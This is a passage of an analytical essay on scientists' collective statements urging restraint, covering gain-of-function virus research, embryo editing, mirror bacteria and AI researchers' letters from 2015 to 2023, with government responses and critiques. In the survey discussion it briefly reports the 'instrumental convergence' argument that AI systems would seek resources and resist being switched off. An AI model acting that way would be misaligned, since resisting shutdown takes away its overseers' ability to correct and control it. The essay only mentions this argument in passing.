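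If the Cambridge statement had been the only one, a minister could have taken it for the view of the profession. Because both statements were public, the disagreement was common knowledge. That gave a more accurate picture of expert opinion, but it made restraint harder to coordinate. A laboratory director who was willing to hold back if others did could see that the two best-known groups in the field opposed limits on experiments. In the two-lab game, she should then have put the chance of their holding back voluntarily close to zero.

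Hundreds of scientists signed one statement or the other. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, used 19,257 of the signatories' papers to identify their collaborators and specialties. Working in virology or immunology predicted support for the research better than working in public health predicted opposition to it. Supporters came from a close-knit field, while opponents came from many fields and were more likely than supporters to take the same side as their collaborators.

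Virologists may have understood the safeguards better than outsiders did, or they may have had more to lose from a halt. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, most of the people who asked for a halt would not have had to stop any work of their own. The signers of the Berg letter, by contrast, had asked their rivals to join them in stopping.

### What only the funder could stop

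On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause applied to every federal agency but allowed exceptions for urgent public health or national security needs. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the NIH had then exempted ten of them.

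It is hard to tell how much the Cambridge statement contributed to the pause. Epstein describes the pause as a response to the laboratory accidents, and the Cambridge group was responding to the same accidents. But what the government did somewhat resembled what the group had asked for. The pause was to last until the end of a "deliberative process", for which the government commissioned a long risk-benefit analysis from a private contractor. The government also held two meetings through the National Academies, which Scientists for Science had named as a suitable host, so officials seem to have taken ideas from both groups.

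The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. It reviewed four proposals in the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the harmless part of the third and rejected the fourth.

Either very little of this research was going on or most of it escaped review. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might produce such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition, which would also be a problem. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease official, shouted at each other over whether the NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work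 that met the official criteria for review.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier rules with a ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers all pathogens and seven kinds of result, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. Researchers must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and a new review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals certified as falling outside it each year. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Agencies were due to put the new rules into practice in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

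These penalties are much stronger than anything the flu researchers imposed on themselves in 2012, but they work only on people who want federal money. The United States Government concedes that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the nearest thing to a general rule is an existing programme that controls who may possess certain listed germs. The 2026 policy reaches a little further than its predecessors, because a university that takes any federal money for life sciences must also report dangerous work that others fund.

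A funder also gives up influence when it withdraws. The NIH's grant for the Wuhan work required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. The new policy bars federal life science funding in "countries of concern", so American officials will have no grants there to attach such conditions to.

Lipsitch had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, but these did not satisfy him. He said that so much about the policy is uncertain that it could turn out too lenient or too strict in practice. *Science & Technology Review* (2026), a Chinese magazine that quotes him, also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Unlike the recombinant DNA researchers, who had largely written their own rules, virologists spent years arguing in public about theirs, and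 after the Covid-19 pandemic politicians who suspected a laboratory leak wrote rules that few on either side had asked for.

### Embryo editing before 2018

Doctors can edit genes in an adult's blood or liver cells without affecting the patient's children. Editing an early embryo changes every cell, including future eggs or sperm, so later generations inherit any mistake. Embryo editing became feasible after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

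In March 2015 two groups responded within a week of each other. Edward Lanphier, who ran a company developing gene editing for adult patients, and four co-authors proposed in *Nature* that scientists voluntarily stop modifying human embryos, even in the laboratory. In *Science*, 18 authors including Berg, David Baltimore and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna "strongly discouraged" any attempt to produce a gene-edited child but supported research. That December an international summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired, concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus".

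The summit set no date and did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further and described conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable. A cautious reader would have seen that nobody was close to meeting these conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, reportedly cited the committee's report in his application for ethical approval.

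In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He spoke a few days later at the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, even though they had never agreed on a moratorium. He seems to have expected admiration, at least in the long run, and a penalty he didn't foresee couldn't have deterred him.

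### The people who knew

Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans, and at least one knew of the pregnancy. The Associated Press obtained emails showing that He told Craig Mello about the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, objected that He was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, said he had argued with He at length that February. A later Stanford inquiry found that Porteus and two colleagues had not taken part in the project and had expressed serious concerns to He.

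None of them made it public. He had told them in confidence, some thought they had dissuaded him, and it wasn't obvious whom to inform, since the 2015 statements had not set up an office to receive such reports. Each also had little idea what the others knew, and so could assume that someone better placed would intervene.

In 1971 a telephone call from Robert Pollack was enough to persuade Paul Berg to postpone a planned experiment. Private criticism works on people who care about the critic's opinion and aren't committed to going ahead. He Jiankui had enough money, patients and skill to continue without his critics' help, and only publicity or an official could have stopped him.

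### The 2019 call and the law

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on implanting edited embryos. They included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They suggested that no country allow the practice for five years. After that, a country could allow it if it gave public notice, allotted time for international discussion, and judged that its own society broadly agreed.

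This proposal was more specific than the summit's formula, and the NIH supported it. But Doudna did not sign, and Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar with Berg, thought a moratorium too rigid for a field changing so quickly. Almost nobody defended what He Jiankui had done. The two sides disagreed about whether a formal ban would be hard to lift later. That worry is reasonable, but giving the ban an end date would address much of it.

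In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. An amendment to China's criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the gravest cases. China fairly clearly acted because of He's experiment more than because of any declaration. Chinese scientists had condemned He within a day of the news, which may have made it easier for the government to do the same.

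Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a ban it must renew with each year's budget. Congress also forbids federal funding of research that destroys embryos, so the NIH has no grants to withdraw. Withholding federal money stopped 21 virus projects in 2014, but it would not stop a company with private investors.

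In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, whose founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company was testing its method on cells.

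In May 2025 two international societies for cell and gene therapy and the industry's trade association called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat people who are already ill, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. Like the Göttingen physicists who hoped to build reactors, they gained something by distancing themselves from the dangerous use of their technology. That gain doesn't make them insincere, but it means investors in embryo editing can learn little from their signatures about what a company in that business would be willing to give up.

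### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium made entirely of these opposite forms might live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

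In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and supported the warning with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create such organisms, however strict the containment, unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe, and they asked funders not to support the work. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. BBC Science Focus reports that the EU, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

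The signatures of those former builders are the most credible on the list, because they gave up a line of research they understood and had found exciting. But they changed their minds before they signed. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published with the warning, reports that a detailed discussion of the risks persuaded them, and that most scientists had assumed mirror organisms would hardly interact with normal life. The builders then used the declaration to tell everybody else what they had concluded.

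Not everyone accepted the warning about mirror life. In a report by AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, a critic named Perrin objected that it did not adequately cover how the immune system might adapt or the many drugs that could help. Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment without making mirror life, though researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

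The authors then organised meetings through a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held conferences in 2025. At the fund's request, the US National Academies ran a workshop that considered rules for the technical milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium. Two American universities hosted another meeting, attended by more than 125 people, with money from the fund and the NIH. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life (2025)*, participants did not debate whether such work should ever happen, and discussed how governance could develop alongside the science. This focus differed considerably from the original recommendation, even though the same fund had helped pay for the meeting.

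Several American funders have said that they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) identifies mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key precursors. The American policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its list of dangerous research. *Science & Technology Review* notes that no government has yet banned the work by law.

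### How much was left to spend

Those who warned against mirror life had a great advantage over the virologists' critics, because almost nobody stood to lose a career or a company if the research stopped. To illustrate the effect of earlier spending, suppose a finished project is worth 5 units to a laboratory, and colleagues and funders would impose a penalty of 2 on anyone who went ahead.

| Project | Cost still to pay | Gain from finishing | Gain after the penalty |
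|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, not yet begun | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Expensive, three-quarters paid for | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cheap, not yet begun | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The same penalty deters the first laboratory but not the second. The second cannot recover the money it has already spent, so it weighs the prize only against the small remaining cost. In practice it would also have trained staff, impatient investors and perhaps some political allies. Before any laboratory is ahead, none knows whether a ban would stop it from winning or save it from losing, so all of them can judge the proposal more impartially.

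The last row is closer to embryo editing. The scientists who spoke up in 2015 were also early, more than three years before He Jiankui's announcement, but CRISPR was so cheap that one determined group could finish the work in secret. An early warning is therefore most useful when the remaining work is long and expensive. Experts cited by BBC Science Focus think mirror life would take another 10 to 30 years. A laboratory that values a reward one year away at 90 per cent of the same reward now would value one 20 years away at only about 12 per cent, which makes the later reward easier to give up.

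Those long timescales also make it hard to verify that the warning worked. No group is known to be building a mirror organism, but few were trying before the warning, and nobody could have finished by now. The builders who turned to other work are good evidence that the argument persuades some experts. There is no evidence yet of what a laboratory would do if it were two years from success, or what a government would do if it believed a rival was that close.

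A harder decision, about research that is valuable in itself, may come sooner. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of bioscience could inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. For example, a cheap method for making large mirror proteins would help drug companies, but it would also reduce the cost in the first row of the table. Scientists who agree that nobody should build the bacterium disagree about how far research that leads towards it should go. *Risky Business*, a proposal from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends an agreement among funders and screening of customers who buy critical reagents, synthetic enzymes and AI software for designing enzymes. Screening would also cover privately funded laboratories, if suppliers in every country took part.

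## AI researchers' statements from 2015 to 2023: the Asilomar principles, the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement

Scientists warned against mirror life in 2024, before any laboratory had much to lose. AI researchers made their first widely signed statement at a similarly early stage, in January 2015, when the best systems could label photographs and play old video games. Many of the same people signed further statements in 2023, when some of them ran companies that had raised billions of dollars from investors.

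### The research letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pledge against autonomous weapons, published the letter a week after holding a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to human survival. The letter eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures.

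The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. It didn't mention extinction or ask anyone to stop anything, so people who later disagreed sharply could sign it together. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and has dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

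The letter had an unusually traceable result. On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, announced a $10 million gift for research grants to carry out its recommendations, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Musk might have given the money anyway, but applicants could see from the letter and its attached list of research questions what the money was for. The request was also easy to meet, because a scientist who takes a grant to study AI safety benefits whatever other scientists do. The letter therefore did not have to make anyone confident about how a rival would behave.

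### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and other experts to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they agreed on a text. The organisers condensed existing reports into a list of principles, which attendees revised by survey before they arrived. Small groups then rewrote the list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle. Finally, the organisers asked all attendees which versions they supported and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent backed.

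This measured opinion more carefully than the show of hands in 1975, but it measured support for each principle separately. If exactly 90 per cent of attendees had supported each one, and their views on different principles were unrelated, only 0.9²³, or about 9 per cent, would have supported all 23. Real opinions overlap more, so the share would be higher, but signing the whole list still did not mean agreeing with every line. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, accepted the principle that warned against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities. But he said it bothered him because it seemed to suggest that superhuman AI was close, which he thought "a distraction" from job losses and terrorism.

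The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on racing, was that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". It did not specify the standards or how one team could check that another was meeting them, so a lab could endorse the principle and still train new systems as fast as it could. About 5,700 people signed the list, including Musk, Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

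Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, raised another difficulty in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, calling the meeting "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". The molecular biologists of 1974, by contrast, had mostly known one another, read the same journals and applied to the same funder.

The closest match to the principles in a lab's conduct is the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival deserved its help. Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leaders, had signed the principles, but the charter does not cite them, and OpenAI's founders had talked about the danger of a race before the conference. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI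 Principles 2023* (2023) records a California legislative resolution that supports all 23 principles as guiding values, although a resolution of this kind binds no company.

The organisers did not think the principles had worked. In their next major letter, in 2023, they quoted the principle that advanced AI should be planned for with great care, and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

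### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce.

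The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the recombinant DNA moratorium as a precedent. The Berg letter, which called for that moratorium, and the pause letter both asked for a temporary halt to a defined kind of work. But the biologists who signed the Berg letter were suspending their own experiments, whereas very few of the pause letter's signers worked at the leading AI labs. The institute's staff wrote the pause letter with advice from researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and most signers first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

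The limit was also ambiguous, because "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to test scores or to the computing power used in training. The institute suggested computing power, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much it had used to train GPT-4, so engineers at other companies could not be sure whether their next training run would break the pause.

A limit at the level of GPT-4 would also have affected the labs unequally. OpenAI was ahead and would have had to pause, while a lab with a weaker system could have used the six months to catch up within the limit. The institute answered a similar worry about China by saying six months was too short for others to catch up. That may have been true of most developers, but probably not of OpenAI's nearest rivals.

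The organisers had trouble with the signatures too. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names. Early lists included Xi Jinping and LeCun, neither of whom had signed. The institute then tightened its checks. Its page shows 31,810 signatures, while other accounts give more than 50,000, perhaps because they include unverified names. The false names mattered more than the exact total, because a lab head can learn from a list what other people think only if she can trust that they signed it, and she could not trust this one for the first few days.

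No lab announced a pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) concluded in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own review, that the companies had if anything sped up. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its planned answer to GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the leading lab may have observed part of the pause without intending to. Musk, the most famous signer, had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced it in July. Like the senders in Charness's experiment who had already made their choice, he had begun to act before he signed.

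### What the signers expected

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked 143 early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Thirty-seven replied, and 21 of those gave interviews. They found that almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and one person who asked to remain anonymous had not read the whole text. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. But all of them thought companies were moving too fast, and they hoped to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

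The sample is small, and people who answer students' emails may differ from those who don't. But if the respondents were typical, their expectations help explain why the letter failed as a coordination device. If even the people calling for the pause expected nobody to stop, a lab director had no reason to think her rivals were more likely to stop.

One interviewee, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely partly because each company did not trust the others to stop. The institute likewise believed that the labs would welcome a pause but felt pressure to continue. Both described an assurance game. Perilli instead thought that people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would not let researchers or ethicists get in their way, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

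Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, suggested a smaller effect. He said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since an executive who wanted to delay a product could point to it. In the two-lab game, this would raise a lab's payoff for holding back while the other races, so each lab would need less confidence that the other will hold back too. Reiner thought companies had probably slowed down a little, but added that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without the letter.

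### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction on 30 May 2023, with more than 350 signatures. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* reported that most of the field's influential leaders had not signed the March letter but did sign the May statement.

| | March letter | May statement |
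|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Request | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction risk as "a global priority" |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |
| How organisers checked names | Tightened checks after false names appeared | Confirmed by email or personal contact |
| How outsiders could check compliance | The letter asked for a "verifiable" pause but gave no method | There was nothing to check |

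The same executives did not sign the March pause letter, which would have stopped their largest projects, but about ten weeks later they signed the extinction-risk statement, which required nothing of them. They may have had other objections to the letter (Altman complained that it lacked technical detail), but the contrast suggests that their May signatures were good evidence of what they believed and weak evidence of what they would give up.

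Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had deliberately kept the text short. He told the *New York Times* that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). By the same calculation as for the Asilomar principles, if nine in ten experts would support each of 30 measures, and their views on each were unrelated, only about 4 per cent would support them all.

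Short joint statements also have limits. George McGowan argued in a reader comment, reprinted in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, that such a text can be only as strong as the important signer with the lowest estimate of the risk will accept. In March, by contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large training runs, but no head of a leading lab joined him.

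Signers disagreed about even the 22-word extinction-risk statement. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it but explained two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he writes that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and should have focused on the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. His name therefore misled anyone who assumed that every signer feared extinction, and readers could not tell how many other signers did not fear it either.

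### Making private worries public

Hendrycks also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said people in the AI community wrongly believed that only "a handful of doomers" were worried. Kuran described the same kind of preference falsification, on a larger scale, in eastern Europe.

There is some evidence that Hendrycks was right about researchers' hidden worry. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. The median was the same in a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement. The 2023 warnings seem to have changed researchers' willingness to speak more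 than their beliefs, although survey respondents may not be typical of the field.

Unlike an anonymous survey, a signed list showed a researcher which of her colleagues were worried. In a forum discussion called *Statement on AI Extinction*, one commenter complained that the organisers were publishing new signatures too slowly. He pointed out that most academics would never work with Hinton or Hassabis, and needed to know who at their own institution had signed. The physicists who boycotted missile defence research in the 1980s had met this need by publishing results for each department.

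The list included professors from leading Chinese institutions, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so an American official could see that some prominent scientists in China shared the concern. Bertrand Russell had wanted signers from both Cold War blocs for the same reason in 1955.

But several people who controlled the largest budgets did not sign, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, though senior colleagues of both did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta signed either. Nadella had announced that "a race starts today" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine in February. Two of his senior technologists signed in May, but their signatures gave Google no assurance that he had changed his mind.

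A later survey suggests that experts agreed more readily on general concern than on the reasons for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The experts who worried least also knew the fewest such concepts. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

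### What governments did next

Governments acted quickly in 2023, and it is tempting to credit the statements. The order of events makes this less convincing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models |
| 16 May | Altman asks the US Senate to license the most powerful models |
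| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order |

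Sunak responded to the extinction statement within a day or so, writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and he announced the summit about a week later. But he also wrote that he had pressed the companies for safeguards the previous week and had already raised the subject at the G7. The lab heads who signed the statement had earlier told him their concerns in person, so it did not bring the subject to his attention, but it may have helped him persuade other governments and British voters that a summit about extreme risks was justified.

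The American case is similar. A new White House research plan that called for work on "existential risk" came out a week before the statement, though the Center for AI Safety's newsletter presented it as a sign that attitudes were changing rapidly. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) already cited the plan on 30 May, along with a mention of extinction risk by Downing Street. Attitudes probably were changing, since the president's press secretary had laughed at a question about AI causing extinction a few months before the statement, and nobody at the White House laughed after it.

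In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would do internal and external testing of new systems before release, protect their models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. None agreed to delay or limit training. Meta made the same promises as OpenAI and Anthropic, although its leaders had not signed the extinction-risk statement in May. If signing had led companies to accept these commitments, Meta should have been more reluctant than the others. The White House's request, with its implied threat of legislation, seems a better explanation.

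The best evidence for the pause letter's influence is the overlap between its proposals and the executive order. The letter called for tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, and for ways to mark AI-generated content. The order required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that figure. The letter had proposed a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and seven months later a threshold above GPT-4 became official policy, but it triggered reporting instead of a halt. The overlap suggests influence, but by 2023 many AI policy researchers recommended computing thresholds, and Altman had asked for licences.

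The governments that signed the Bletchley declaration, including those of the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but set no limits on development. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which still tests the most capable models. Aguirre lists the summit, the order and the European Union's AI Act among the developments of the pause letter's first year. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, so the letter could have affected only the rules for general-purpose models that negotiators added later.

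Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The revocation shows how little the duty depended on the people who had signed the declarations. Companies that had accepted the duty in 2023 no longer had a federal obligation to report, and no declaration had committed them to continue.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did harm. He welcomed it at the time, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he calls that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. They can treat every warning as a demand to have stopped at GPT-4, which looks harmless in hindsight. It is hard to measure how much this has mattered, but it shows a disadvantage of naming a specific limit, since everyone can see afterwards whether disaster followed when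 developers passed it.

### Whether extinction warnings hide other harms

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), had a particular reason to object to the pause letter, whose first footnote cited a paper she had co-written, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence of "profound risks". That paper was about the harm language models already cause, for example by repeating prejudices in their training text. In DAIR's response, Gebru and her co-authors argued that harm comes from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. DAIR republished the response when the extinction statement appeared, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

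The philosopher Émile Torres and Gebru argue that many people who fear superhuman AI share utopian ideas about the far future with the people racing to build it, and that both groups neglect those whom AI harms today. This may be true of some of the organisers, but it fits signers such as Schneier badly. And the warnings could be correct even if they came from this worldview.

Lazar and colleagues accepted that a future AI system might conceivably run out of control, but denied that this was urgent. They thought people using AI recklessly or maliciously would do similar damage much sooner. They added that if the signers really believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. Executives in a prisoner's dilemma can believe this and still keep going, but the challenge showed that readers had learned little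 from the statement about what its signers would do.

Hendrycks replied that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as addressing only those harms. The Center for AI Safety also backed proposals from AI ethics groups, such as making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Liability would cover both copyright violations and chemical weapons, so the two sides could support the same law.

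In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of AI, some about catastrophe and others about present problems such as bias and misinformation. They found that the accounts of catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

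This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But it is easier for a reader to worry about two things at once than for a parliament to debate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle whether the warnings affect research funding or regulators' priorities. The organisers of the Bletchley summit, for example, concentrated on the most advanced systems, and many civil society groups complained that this left out workers and discrimination.

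Critics also say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from existing harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds each step of this argument doubtful. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment could itself have made people more afraid of extinction. It also argues that more money for AI would not necessarily make anyone neglect its present harms.

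The statements may have affected ordinary people less than officials and experts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not led the public to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The paper, which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Its advice to campaigners is close to what Gebru had recommended for other reasons.

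Andrew Ng, who taught machine learning to millions of people through his online courses, rejected the claim that AI posed an existential risk. In *Existential Risk?*, he said he respected many of the signers but did not understand their fear. He listed pandemics, climate change and asteroids as dangers that AI could help prevent, and concluded that humanity should develop it faster. Yudkowsky asked whether this should convince someone who thought superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It clearly shouldn't, so Ng first needs to show that AI is less dangerous than the threats it would remove.

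### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from competition. A licensing system costs a large firm little compared with its revenue but may keep a start-up out of the market. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire "and be trusted as the firefighters". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

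The statement itself gives this charge little support, because it does not mention regulation. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, counted more than 250 university professors among the signers, most of whom had no AI company to protect. Warning that a product could be deadly would also be an odd way to advertise it, though a claim to have dangerously powerful technology can attract investors. Neither reply clears the chief executives of the charge, since a company can benefit from professors' sincere fears.

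The companies' responses to actual laws are better evidence. Altman proposed licences in May 2023, which fits the suspicion. In the same month he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then partly withdrew the threat, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties only on developers of the most expensive models, and so would not have protected the large companies from small competitors. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition counts against the idea that they wanted regulation in general, but one would expect it if they wanted only rules that burdened their competitors more than themselves.

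## Calls for red lines and a ban on superintelligence, 2023 to early 2026

The extinction statement of May 2023 required nothing of its signatories. Over the next three years, several groups called for rules instead, first for limits that no AI system should cross and later for a ban on superintelligence.

### Joint texts by Chinese and Western scientists

In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, 19 people signed a joint statement at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained a system. Russell added that those who couldn't do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists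 from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

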